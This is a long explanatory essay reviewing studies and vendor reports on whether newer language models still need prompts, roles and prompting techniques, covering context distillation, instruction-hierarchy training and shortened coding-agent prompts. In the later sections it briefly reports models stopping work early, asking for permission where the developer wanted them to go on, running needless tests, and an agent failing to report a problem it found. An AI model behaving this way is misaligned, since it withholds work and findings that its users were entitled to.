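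| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.1 | 49.6 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.5 | 44.9 | 48.5 | 50.6 |

PRISM scored highest for every model, and its gate did much to preserve accuracy. Qwen's exam accuracy fell from 71.7% to 67.4% with the adapter always on, but stayed at 71.7% with the gate, which used the adapter on only about 6% of exam questions. For the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the gate kept the adapter off for at least 97% of requests, so the adapter could add little.

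The improvements are small compared with the noise. Qwen's average rating on open-ended tasks rose from 7.56 to 7.76 out of 10, while the category scores behind it have error margins of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. PRISM also lost some of the prompt's benefit. The safety persona raised Qwen's average refusal rate for harmful requests by 7 points and Llama's by 9.1, but with PRISM, Qwen's gain shrank to 3.4 points and Llama's disappeared.

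It is also unclear how much the roles contributed to the gains. Personas in the prompt had made Mistral's open-ended answers much worse, yet the adapter trained on persona answers scored 8.90 even without the gate, slightly above the original model's 8.74. The adapter probably did better than the persona-prompted model it learned from because the third stage discarded that model's worse answers. A model might improve just as much by answering twice with no persona and training on the better answer, but Hu and colleagues did not include that control.

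Training the adapter, which has about 21 million weights, takes little compute. It used 600 examples and about 45 minutes on one data-centre GPU. The gate is the weak part. Its final accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 53% for always predicting the more common outcome. It also stops developers from merging the adapter with others in the usual ways. The researchers tested PRISM only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and left out their mixture-of-experts model because fine-tuning it was unstable. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the persona descriptions, although the researchers describe the process as needing no outside model.

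### Needing a prompt is different from responding to one

So far the question has been whether a model still needs the prompt. For a prompt $c$ and some measure of quality $Q$, the need is the quality lost by leaving the prompt out:

$$\text{need} = Q(c) - Q(\text{no prompt}).$$

Response is how much the output changes when the prompt changes, for better or worse. One could measure it as the divergence between the answers to the same request under two prompts:

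$$\text{response} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid c_1, x)\,\|\,p(y \mid c_2, x)\big).$$

A model that doesn't need a role can still respond strongly to one. In the Wharton tests, expert roles did not reliably improve o4-mini's accuracy, but roles that implied ignorance reduced it.

Distillation pulls the two apart very clearly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, distilled a prompt into a model and then gave the prompt back. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on 500 medical exam questions, with a system prompt optimised for the task:

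| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 73.2% |
| After distillation | 74.8% | 65.3% |
| After distillation with an added penalty | 74.7% | 75.3% |

Before training, the prompt raised the model's score by 13.2 points. After training, the model no longer needed the prompt, and adding it back lowered the score by 9.5 points. The model answered 63.1% of the questions correctly both with and without the prompt, so the prompt fixed about 2% of the answers and broke about 12%. Adding the prompt back lowered the score in 8 of the 14 set-ups that Wang and colleagues tried. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may not replicate.

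The cause is that the objective for context distillation constrains $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the trained model's output without the prompt, but not its output with the prompt. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the two outputs, which removed the loss in performance in this case. But in a navigation game where the prompt was still useful after training, the same penalty cut the success rate with the prompt from 86.5% to 70.1%. Training a model to ignore a prompt is therefore a good idea only if the model has already learned everything useful in the prompt.

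### Some training makes prompts more powerful

A company that builds a product on a chat model needs the model to obey the company's system prompt even when a user's message contradicts it. Stating this priority in the prompt helps little, according to earlier work reviewed in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), and reliable obedience seems hard to get without extra training.

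Such training can use very simple conflicts. In one from *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the system prompt tells the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. Training two models to prefer the response that obeys the system prompt improved their results on four benchmarks with quite different conflicts. In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) made obedience to the system prompt a constraint in reinforcement learning, so that the model learned to follow the user's requests only in ways that satisfied the constraint. Their models obeyed the system prompt more often, and the models' attention shifted towards its words.

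*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also trains general instruction following in a separate stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks. DeepSeek's results show why that may be necessary. R1-Zero, trained only on reasoning, scored 46.6% on a test of following explicit instructions, while the final R1, which had several further kinds of training, scored 83.3%. Their scores on the AIME math exam differed much less, at 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1.

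None of these studies measured roles. Zhou and colleagues provide closer evidence by comparing base and post-trained models. They found that post-training made persona effects anywhere from somewhat weaker to about five times as strong. It is therefore plausible that post-trained models need roles less but respond to them more, though not in every case.

Other training weakens a model's response to the prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current instruction tuning made models worse at adapting to a pattern given in the prompt, although examples could still bring out their general abilities. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately caused a much more extreme loss. They trained models always to choose the same side on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours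 the group. Then they asked the models new questions, both neutrally and with an explicit instruction to answer from one side or the other.

The models soon took the trained side on nearly every neutral question. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the opposite side, and in Llama 3.1 the ability fell almost to zero. The models could no longer pick out which answer matched the requested view, so mostly this didn't look like refusal. A short round of training on that recognition task brought both abilities back to over 90%, and the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition questions were worded much like the steering instructions, which may have helped. Still, the result shows that a developer can change how a model responds to instructions and leave its default mostly alone.

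These findings are consistent if a model learns to use a prompt only when the prompt matters during training. Obedience training varies the instruction and rewards whichever answer follows it, while Dierking and colleagues rewarded the same side every time. An experiment by Snell and colleagues also suggests this. They trained a model to perform a different task for each of several index numbers. When each number always came with its own kind of text, the model scored 68% with the right number and 61% with the wrong one, so it was mostly relying on the text. When they mixed all the texts with all the numbers, it scored 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one.

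If a role always accompanies the same sort of request in training, the model can therefore easily learn to respond in that role without being given it, and may learn to ignore the role instruction. Training on many roles with the same requests should teach the model to follow the instruction.

### Training cannot absorb what differs between users

Context distillation can drive its loss towards zero because the prompt $c$ is fixed. Now suppose that both tenants and landlords type "Review this lease" and attach the same document. The prompted model reviews it from the tenant's side if the prompt mentions a tenant, and from the landlord's side otherwise. If 70% of users are tenants, the best unprompted copy of this behaviour is the average: it takes the tenant's side 70% of the time, whoever is asking. The divergence can't fall below

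$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.61,$$

however large the model or long the training. The average also serves people badly. It takes the wrong side for $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of them. Always siding with the tenant would be wrong for 30%, and without a clue about who is asking, no model can do better than that.

Reinforcement learning tends to push a model towards the majority's answer. In the standard form that Dierking and colleagues analyse, training multiplies an answer's odds over another by $e^{\beta\Delta}$ if its reward is higher by $\Delta$, where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker pull back towards the base model. If the two sides start equally likely, $\beta$ is 50 and the tenant's side gets a reward 0.1 higher, the odds become about 148 to 1. The preference of a slight majority of raters can thus become a nearly fixed default. Dierking and colleagues propose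 a training method that keeps the default close to a chosen mix of views. This controls how often each view appears, but it can't match the view to the user.

Their example is an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products by default and should change it when told the user is vegan. This default does little harm as long as the assistant still adjusts readily to what the user says. If training has also weakened that tendency, the user gets the same recipe even after saying they are vegan.

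A user doesn't always have to state whether they are the tenant or the landlord. The model might infer this from the conversation, or get it from the user's answer to a question or a note saved from an earlier chat, but in each case the information still reaches the model through its input. A developer could also train a separate adapter for each user, which could capture lasting preferences. But the same person may rent one flat and let out another, so the input would still have to indicate which lease they mean.

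## Have prompting techniques lost their effect on newer models?

Researchers have found that some prompting techniques help newer models less than they helped older ones, though the decline is often small, while other techniques have kept their effect or become more useful. These findings only partly fit the idea that training gradually builds the effect of good prompts into models, in which case each technique should help less with every generation. The tests mostly stop at models from 2024 and 2025. For the models of 2026, the main evidence comes from companies that shortened their own prompts and published only a few of the results.

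### Worked examples helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested three pairs of models on writing Python functions: GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and Mistral-7B and Mistral-Large. The tasks came from real open-source projects, and a function counted as correct if it passed the project's tests. Each model attempted every task three times with each of five prompts. The researchers dropped 23 of the original 218 tasks because they couldn't extract usable code from some of the answers, which left 195.

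The plain prompt contained the task and a request for one Python function. The other four added something to it:

- Few-shot prompting added two examples of inputs and outputs.
- Chain-of-thought prompting asked the model to think carefully and explain its answer step by step.
- Contrastive prompting asked for steps too, and added two correct worked explanations and two wrong ones. The researchers made the wrong ones by shuffling the variables, numbers and names in correct explanations.
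- Program-of-thought prompting asked the model to express all its reasoning steps in code.

The table shows how many more or fewer tasks each model solved with each technique than with the plain prompt, averaged over the three runs:

| Model | Solved with plain prompt | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Contrastive | Program-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
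| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral-Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

Rudyk and colleagues express these changes as percentages of the plain prompt's score. On that scale, the few-shot gain fell from about 10% with GPT-3.5 to about 3% with GPT-4o. The decline amounts to only a few tasks, since the examples helped GPT-3.5 solve about eight more and GPT-4o about two more. The study includes no significance tests, and running the same 195 tasks three times gives little evidence of how the models would do on other tasks.

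The researchers conclude that newer GPT models generally benefit less from structured prompts, but their results support this only for few-shot prompting. Contrastive prompting helped GPT-4o slightly more than it had GPT-3.5. The other two techniques hadn't helped GPT-3.5, so there was no earlier benefit to lose.

In the Qwen pair, the two techniques that use examples went from harmful to helpful. The clearest declines were in the Mistral pair, where chain-of-thought and program-of-thought prompting helped the first model and hurt the second. But Mistral-Large has about 123 billion parameters and Mistral-7B has 7 billion, so the change may have more to do with size than with generation.

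There is also reason to doubt that the few-shot gain declined with GPT-4o. Rudyk and colleagues took their tasks and some of their prompts from an earlier study by Khojah and colleagues. On the same 195 tasks, that study found that few-shot prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47.7% to 51.6%, a gain of 3.9 points. Rudyk and colleagues measured a gain of 1.3 points for GPT-4o, from 42.3% to 43.6%, and 4.3 points for GPT-3.5. With the earlier measurement for GPT-4o, the gain would be only slightly smaller than for GPT-3.5.

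Khojah and colleagues had also told the model to act as a software developer who follows best practices. This role instruction had no significant effect on correctness. Rudyk and colleagues left it out, so their study doesn't show whether role instructions lose their effect over time.

### Techniques that helped GPT-4o hurt o1-mini

All six of those models answer without reasoning at length first. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini. It applied published prompting techniques, many of them developed for GPT-3.5, to writing, translating and summarising code.

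On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the share that GPT-4o solved only from 90.4% to 91.5%, and the share that o1-mini solved from 93.9% to 94.1%. GPT-4o solved 96.3% with AgentCoder, a more elaborate technique that uses separate calls to the model to write code and tests, runs the tests, and sends the results back for repairs.

Wang and colleagues then removed the test results and the rounds of repair but kept AgentCoder's prompts. GPT-4o's score dropped to 87.8%, below its score when given only the problem. So the prompts alone didn't help here, and the improvement came from running the code and telling the model what had gone wrong.

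The two models differed most when they had to summarise a function in one short comment. A judge model rated the comments from 1 to 5, using 250 functions in each of two programming languages. These are some of the average ratings:

| Prompt | GPT-4o, Java | GPT-4o, Python | o1-mini, Java | o1-mini, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 4.14 | 3.71 | 4.23 | 4.12 |
| Four worked examples | 4.19 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.00 |
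| Answer five questions about the function first | 4.26 | 4.31 | 3.98 | 4.09 |
| Find and correct errors in the first answer | 4.42 | 4.46 | 3.76 | 3.71 |
| Description of an expert as system prompt | 4.44 | 4.26 | 3.98 | 4.04 |

Every technique, including the expert description, which is a long role instruction, raised GPT-4o's ratings and lowered o1-mini's. With most of them, GPT-4o overtook o1-mini. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra material disrupted o1-mini's reasoning. They also mention that o1-mini's outputs were longer and looser in format, so a simpler possibility is that the judge marked down rambling comments even when they were accurate.

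The table also doesn't show a decline over time. OpenAI released o1-mini only four months after GPT-4o, as a small, cheap reasoning model and not as GPT-4o's successor. The comparison is some evidence that reasoning models need different prompts, but weaker evidence that newer models need fewer.

In one of the translation tests, from Python to Java, adding a single worked example raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 0% to 77.6% and o1-mini's from 8.5% to 80.3%. Both models could probably translate the code without the example, but they had often returned a complete class where the tests expected a single function. The example showed them which format to use, which they couldn't have guessed reliably however good they were at Java.

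### A strict prompt stopped helping with GPT-5

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, describes a "Prompting Inversion", in which a prompt that helps one model makes a stronger one perform worse. He compared three prompts on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The first was the bare question, and the second asked the model to think step by step and state its final answer clearly. The third, which he calls Sculpting, gave the model a role, "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", and strict rules to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem and no outside common sense.

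| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.0% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.4% |
| Strict rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.0% |

The strict prompt beat the step-by-step prompt by 4 points with GPT-4o, but lost to it by 2.4 points on the full set with GPT-5. Khan describes the rules as protecting the older model from mistakes but restricting the newer one.

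The strict prompt didn't do worse than the bare question, though. GPT-5 got 79 problems wrong with each. The strict prompt had stopped helping, but its only harm was that someone who used it missed out on the better step-by-step prompt.

The evidence that the strict prompt ever beat the other one is thin. On GPT-4o, their scores differed by four problems out of 100. Even if the strict prompt fixed four errors and introduced none, the difference could be chance. When only one of two equally good prompts is right on each of four problems, the same prompt is right on all four one time in eight. The GPT-5 result is firmer, because a difference of 48 errors to 79 on 1,317 problems is unlikely to be luck.

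Gains also have to shrink as a model approaches a perfect score. GPT-5 got 97 of the 100 problems right with the bare question, so no prompt could have added more than 3 points. A fairer measure for comparing such different models is the share of errors that a prompt removes:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{errors with bare question} - \text{errors with prompt}}{\text{errors with bare question}}$$

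The step-by-step prompt removed 5 of GPT-4o-mini's 14 errors (36%), 5 of GPT-4o's 12 (42%), and 31 of GPT-5's 79 on the full set (39%). Its benefit in points halved between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but the share of errors it removed stayed about the same. The strict prompt removed 50%, 75% and 0% of the three models' errors, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain why it stopped working on GPT-5.

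Khan's scoring may have affected both comparisons. His program first looked for the words "Final Answer:", which only the strict prompt required. If it found neither those words nor a box around the answer, it took the last number in the response. In his example, this method extracts 40 from "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)". Some of the strict prompt's lead on the older models could therefore come from clearer formatting. So could some of the step-by-step prompt's lead over the bare question on GPT-5, because that prompt also included a request for a clear final answer.

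### The worked errors are uneven evidence

Khan prints some of the errors, and a few show how a strict rule can mislead a model. In one problem, a phone is "two times older" than another phone that is one year old. Most people would take this to mean two years old, but with the strict rules, GPT-5 took it to mean two years older, which made the phone three. In another, a lemonade stand sells cups at $2 each on Monday and more cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. GPT-5 treated "the same price" as possibly meaning the same total takings and refused to answer. In a third, it calculated a shirt's sale price but wouldn't take a further 10% off, because the problem hadn't stated the sale price as a number.

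These look like the mistakes one would expect from a model that follows a "no common sense" rule. But Khan compares them only with answers from the step-by-step prompt. The bare question also produced three errors in the same sample, and he doesn't say whether they were on the same problems, so it isn't certain that the rules caused the errors.

The examples meant to show that the rules helped GPT-4o are weaker. He prints four problems:

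- One asks about buying 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absences twice and got $18 instead of $24. The strict prompt got it right.
- One asks how far a runner sprints in a week. Khan counts the step-by-step answer as an error because of a strange remark in the reasoning, but its final answer of 540 metres is correct.
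- One is about cars in a traffic jam, and both prompts got it right.
- One asks for the next term in the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. Khan expects 18, but the gaps between the terms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which makes 17 the natural answer. That is what GPT-4o gave with the step-by-step prompt. The rule stated in the problem doesn't fit its own numbers.

Only the gift bag example supports his explanation. He also lists the strongest model as a GPT-5 preview from October 2024, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so it is unclear which model he tested. The strict prompt also changed several things at once, so he would have had to remove only the ban on common sense to find out whether it was at fault.

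### Anthropic cut most of Claude Code's system prompt

The largest reported cut to a prompt in a widely used product came in July 2026, when Anthropic shortened the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, which lets Claude read and edit a project's files, run commands and test the results. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar, reports that the company removed over 80% of the prompt for the newest Claude models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, and saw "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

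The post describes several kinds of change:

- **Strict rules gave way to general ones.** The old prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. The new one says "Write code that reads like the surrounding code".
- **Examples of how to use tools gave way to clearer tools.** A to-do list tool, for instance, accepts only "pending", "in_progress" or "completed" as the status of a task, which already suggests how to use it.
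- **Long instructions for reviewing and checking code moved into skills**, which are separate files that the model opens when it needs them.
- **Repeated instructions about tools went.** The prompt and the tools' own descriptions had often covered the same ground, and Anthropic kept only the descriptions. The model now looks up some of those only when it wants the tool.

The rule on comments shows why Anthropic thought it could cut so much. Older models often wrote bad comments, so the company banned nearly all of them, even though it knew the ban would be wrong for users who wanted documentation and for code that needed a long explanation. Shihipar writes that newer models judge such cases well enough without a rule. The old rules also clashed with other instructions. In Anthropic's own records, a single request could contain instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and not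 to add comments.

But the 80% cut applies only to the system prompt, and much of the removed text moved elsewhere. A model that opens the code review skill, for example, still reads instructions about code review. The cut shows that these instructions don't always have to be in the model's context, but it doesn't show that the model can do without them.

Prompts have grown as well as shrunk. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Shihipar's account of three stages: early models needed short prompts with many examples, prompts then grew as models became better at understanding them, and now they are shrinking again. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reports a small earlier cut, from 188 lines to 169, when Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

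### What an internal test can show

The test was probably good enough for Anthropic's decision, because the shorter prompt is cheaper to run and the company saw no sign that it made the product worse at coding. The test is much weaker evidence about how models have changed.

"No measurable loss" means that any loss was too small for the test to detect, but Anthropic gives neither the number of tasks nor the scores, so we can't tell how small that is. Suppose there were 500 tasks, and the long and short prompts gave different outcomes on 50 of them. Even if the prompts were equally good, chance would give the difference in tasks solved a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ tasks, or 1.4 percentage points. A real loss of 1 or 2 points could easily go unnoticed.

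Coding evaluations may also fail to test what the deleted rules were for. Anthropic originally wrote strong rules to prevent disasters such as deleting a user's files. If an agent without such a rule deletes files in one session out of 10,000, a test with a few hundred tasks will almost never include such a deletion. The same evaluations might not measure comment quality either, since code can pass its tests with terrible comments.

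The most important missing test is of an older model with the short prompt. If an older Claude model had lost 10 points from the same cut while Opus 5 lost none, that would be good evidence that newer models need fewer instructions. If the older model had also lost nothing, then most of the prompt was never needed. The post says that older models made more mistakes without the rules but gives no figures.

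Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these prompts, notes that Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat apps but not Claude Code's. Others extract the text from the program. Piebald (2026), a team of developers, keeps a list of Claude Code's prompts with the length of each. In June 2026 the list grew from 350 to 515 entries because its coverage became more complete, so the increase doesn't show that the prompt had grown. The answer therefore depends heavily on what one counts. If Anthropic moves a page of instructions from the system prompt to a skill, the system prompt gets shorter but the total stays the same.

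### Other developers found that shorter prompts did as well

The software company Upsun tried the same thing on its own code-review agent after reading Shihipar's post. Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* describes how the developers deleted about 80% of the agent's system prompt and compared the versions mainly on Claude Opus 5. They report that the shorter prompt produced reviews of the same quality about 25% faster and at less than half the cost.

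At the same time, they replaced the agent's four sub-agents with a single reviewer. Each sub-agent had read the same files to look for a different kind of problem, such as security problems or incorrect code. Reading the files once instead of four times would cut the cost a lot even with the old prompt, so the savings are weak evidence of the new prompt's effect.

The quality claim is based on 25 hand-written cases. At first, the short prompt failed some that the long one had passed. After investigating, the developers concluded that the long prompt had passed five of these only because of a phrase that happened to fit the case, and they removed those five from the test.

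That may well have been right. The developers had improved the old prompt by fixing one failed test after another, so it probably fit those tests too closely. Picking the best of many prompts on one set of questions causes the same problem. But they looked for unfair cases among the short prompt's failures, and removing those could only help the short prompt. Testing both prompts on new cases would have settled the matter.

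The set is also small. Even if the short prompt got one review in 20 wrong that the long prompt would have got right, there would be about a 28% chance of seeing no such errors in 25 cases ($0.95^{25} \approx 0.28$).

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of the company's internal tests of coding agents, while the number of tokens fell by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these figures directional and tells developers to check them on their own tasks. It recommends removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and running the same tests after each cut. That is slower than deleting 80% at once, but it shows which instructions mattered. The guide gives no results for an older model with the same shorter prompts, so here too it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 is different or whether the long prompts had always been too long.

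In all of these tests, most of a coding agent's long prompt could be cut without an obvious drop in quality. But the tests all come from companies with a product to sell, and none includes an older model for comparison. A company whose agent got worse after such a cut would also have had less reason to write about it.

### Corrections for an old model can mislead a new one

Long prompts usually grow out of corrections. Maruoka (2026), in *小実験で試す、1〜2年前に作りこんだプロンプト最適化*, recreated this process with a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with its reasoning turned off. He asked it to write code that draws a park with a swing and a bench. In the first drawing, both ropes of the swing met at a single point. He added instructions about where the ropes attach, how thick the seat is and in what order to draw the parts of the bench. He also added sample code for the ropes' shadows. By the time three new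 drawings all met his standard, the prompt had grown from 244 characters to 3,665.

Each of those corrections made sense for that model. A model that can already fit the parts of the task together still has to process every correction, and some may make its output worse.

The simplest reason a prompting technique stops helping is that the new model no longer has the fault it corrected. GPT-5.6 writes shorter answers by default than GPT-5.5, so OpenAI warns that an old instruction to be concise can now make its answers too short. Provencher gives a similar example in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*. Earlier models needed encouragement to test their code, but GPT-6 Astra does so anyway, and the same encouragement may lead it to run unnecessary tests.

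A rule can also apply in situations its author didn't foresee. Another of Upsun's agents, which looks for performance problems in running software, once found a problem but didn't report it. The developers traced this to a narrow rule that somebody had added for an unrelated case and forgotten. They also compared giving that agent an ordered list of checks with only telling it where to find the data and asking for the cause of the slowdown. They say the second prompt works much better, but they give no numbers.

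The chat version of Claude may have had the same trouble with its prose. *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) criticizes Fable 5 and Opus 5 for packing curt points into dense paragraphs, like bullet points without the bullets. It blames this partly on a system prompt that discouraged bullet points. This is one reader's judgement, but anyone could test it by giving the model the same requests with and without the rule.

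Bad instructions can do more harm when a model follows instructions more closely. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than its earlier models and is more sensitive to instructions in skills and other files. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that unclear or conflicting guidance in such a file may make the model stop work early. Provencher has seen this happen with permissions. If an earlier model acted without asking, a developer may have added strongly worded instructions to ask first. GPT-6 Astra follows such limits closely and may stop where the developer would have been happy for it to continue.

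New models also have new habits that require new instructions. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question, formats its answers heavily, and can test small changes more than necessary. OpenAI's guide offers 11 ready-made instructions to correct these and other habits, some of them a full paragraph long. The advice to cut old prompts therefore comes with new text to add, some of which will presumably be out of date when the next model has different habits.

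Developers who use several models have a harder problem. Software projects often keep their instructions for AI agents in shared files, and contributors may be using different models that all read the same files. Provencher points out that guidance that helps Sol or Luna, the less capable models in OpenAI's range, may constrain GPT-6 Astra too much. Deleting it would help Astra but could bring back the old mistakes for contributors who use other models.

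## Which uses of prompts are likely to last?

Prompts that tell a model something it couldn't otherwise know are likely to last, but phrases meant only to make it smarter probably aren't. People who predict the end of prompt engineering mostly mean these phrases, while people who defend it point to the information a model lacks, so they disagree less than they seem to. Software can still find prompts that work better than the ones people write, which doesn't fit easily with either view.

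### Two forecasts, sometimes from the same person

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, thinks prompt engineering is not that important, according to Montti (2026) in *Head Of Anthropic's Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important*. The argument for this view is that models now do much of what a careful prompt used to do, because they infer what the user means, look things up, remember earlier conversations and ask when they are unsure.

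In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of that team says Anthropic trains Claude to make good assumptions when a request is vague. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack channels, remembers preferences, so a team can tell it once to debug outages and ignore warnings. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a focused question when the answer could change the outcome.

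Those who expect prompting to last reply that no model can infer a fact or preference without evidence of it. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) advises, "Don't assume the AI reads minds". Wu seems to hold both views. Right before describing how Claude handles vague requests, she advised people to be as specific as they can.

Some examples of prompts supplying missing information are weak evidence that users will keep needing to supply it. In Google's guide to the Gemini API, a user asks about a slowly blinking yellow light on a router, and the model gives generic advice until the user pastes in the router's troubleshooting guide. A model with web search could have found that guide.

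### What a model can't find out about a lease

Suppose a tenant attaches a lease and asks, "Should I sign this?" The right answer depends on several facts that the request leaves out:

| Missing fact | Where it is | Could a stronger model get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one of the fees is legal | Published law | Yes, by searching |
| What similar flats cost nearby | Online listings | Yes, by searching |
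| When the landlord wants an answer | An email to the tenant | Yes, if the tenant gives it access |
| Whether the tenant may have to move for work | The tenant's own plans | Only if the tenant has mentioned it or the model asks |
| That the landlord promised a new boiler at the viewing | Two people's memories | Only if the tenant mentions it or the model asks |
| Whether the tenant would pay more for the right to leave early | Perhaps nowhere, if the tenant hasn't decided | No, but it can help the tenant decide |

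With better models, tenants need less skill at writing prompts. A tenant may not realise that a spoken promise matters, but a good model could reply with a question about it, as a good lawyer would. The tenant still has to answer the question and decide whether to give the model access to the email, however capable it is.

It is possible to work out what a question is worth. Say that leaving early would cost the tenant $6,000 under this lease, and that a similar flat with a flexible lease costs $400 more over the year. If the chance of having to move is $p$, the best advice without asking costs the tenant $6{,}000p$ or $400 on average, whichever is smaller. If the model knows the answer, the average cost is only $400p$, because only tenants who will move need the flexible lease. The answer is therefore worth

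$$\min(6{,}000p,\ 400) - 400p \text{ dollars}.$$

The answer is worth $320 if the chance of moving is 20%, and $112 if it is 2%. If the model can tell from earlier conversations that the chance is only 0.1%, the answer is worth about $6, and the question may not be worth the tenant's time. So better inference reduces the number of questions worth asking, but the user still has to answer the rest.

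Developers disagree on how readily a model should ask clarifying questions. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 tells the model to try its tools first, for example by checking a calendar, and to ask upfront only if it can't answer without the missing information. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to ask more readily than its earlier models.

### What a chat product's system prompt is for

Anthropic is the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, according to Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. His comparison of the two versions shows which instructions the company dropped or added in April 2026. These are some of them, sorted by purpose:

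| Instruction | Purpose | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump is the current US president | Supply a recent fact | Removed |
| Avoid actions in asterisks and words such as "genuinely" | Correct a habit | Removed |
| Keep answers concise, and attempt a task before asking about minor details | Set a default | Added |
| Search for a suitable tool before claiming to lack access to something | Explain the product | Added |
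| Give no precise diet or exercise targets to a user who shows signs of disordered eating | Set a policy | Added |
| Feel free to decline a one-word answer on a contested issue | Set a policy | Added |

Training could replace both of the removed instructions. The new model's training data ran to January 2026, so it could name the president, and Willison presumes that it no longer had the verbal habits. But the need for recent facts will come back, because every model is used after its training data ends. Unless the model looks those facts up, someone has to put them in the prompt.

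Anthropic could also train the defaults and policies into a later model, but changing them in a prompt is quicker, and what the model needs to know about tools depends on which ones the product has. This example is one revision by one company, and the published text omits the tool descriptions that the model also reads.

Some instructions record a decision that only the developer can make. Anthropic's current guide includes a block of text for payment-handling agents that tells Claude never to send money itself, even if a person says they have approved the payment. Developers who want their agents to send payments have to leave out two of the block's sentences. Even a smarter model couldn't tell from an invoice whether the developer wanted it to send payments. Anthropic also warns that the block guides Claude but doesn't enforce anything, and recommends that a person approve every use of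 a tool that can move money.

### Context engineering takes over part of the work

Context engineering means choosing everything a model is given while it works, including instructions, documents, tools and memory. Anthropic calls prompt engineering a building block of context engineering. Much of the practical advice is about organising information. Anthropic recommends putting long documents above the question and having the model quote the relevant passages before it answers. It also recommends keeping test results and progress notes in files when a job is too long for one session, so that the work can continue in a new session.

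Instructions still need careful writing. The Claude Code team used to tell the model to verify every change to a user interface, which was wrong when a user only wanted a few words changed. Wu advises looking for cases where an instruction doesn't hold and considering how a well-meaning person could misread it. This skill seems likely to last because it doesn't depend on a quirk of the model.

Advice about technique, such as whether to include examples, is less settled. Thariq Shihipar told Willison that removing examples from Claude Code's prompt helped a lot, because the model was more creative than the examples. Anthropic's guide still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format and tone, and Google's guide to the Gemini API recommends always including some. Both views may be right, since examples show a fixed format well but leave little room for a better idea. Wu also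 said that Anthropic's older models still get the full Claude Code prompt, so people who use cheaper or older models may need detailed prompts for longer.

### Developers now recommend roles mainly for manner and function

Anthropic's 2025 article listed role prompting among the techniques that newer models need less. It was published after the guide that said roles improve accuracy and before the current guide, which doesn't say that. In the article, Anthropic suggested replacing "You are a financial advisor" with a request to focus on risk tolerance and long-term growth. It also preferred "You are a helpful assistant" to a role as a world-renowned expert who never makes mistakes, because an overly specific role can make the model less helpful. It still listed "domain expertise framing" as a possible use for complex topics.

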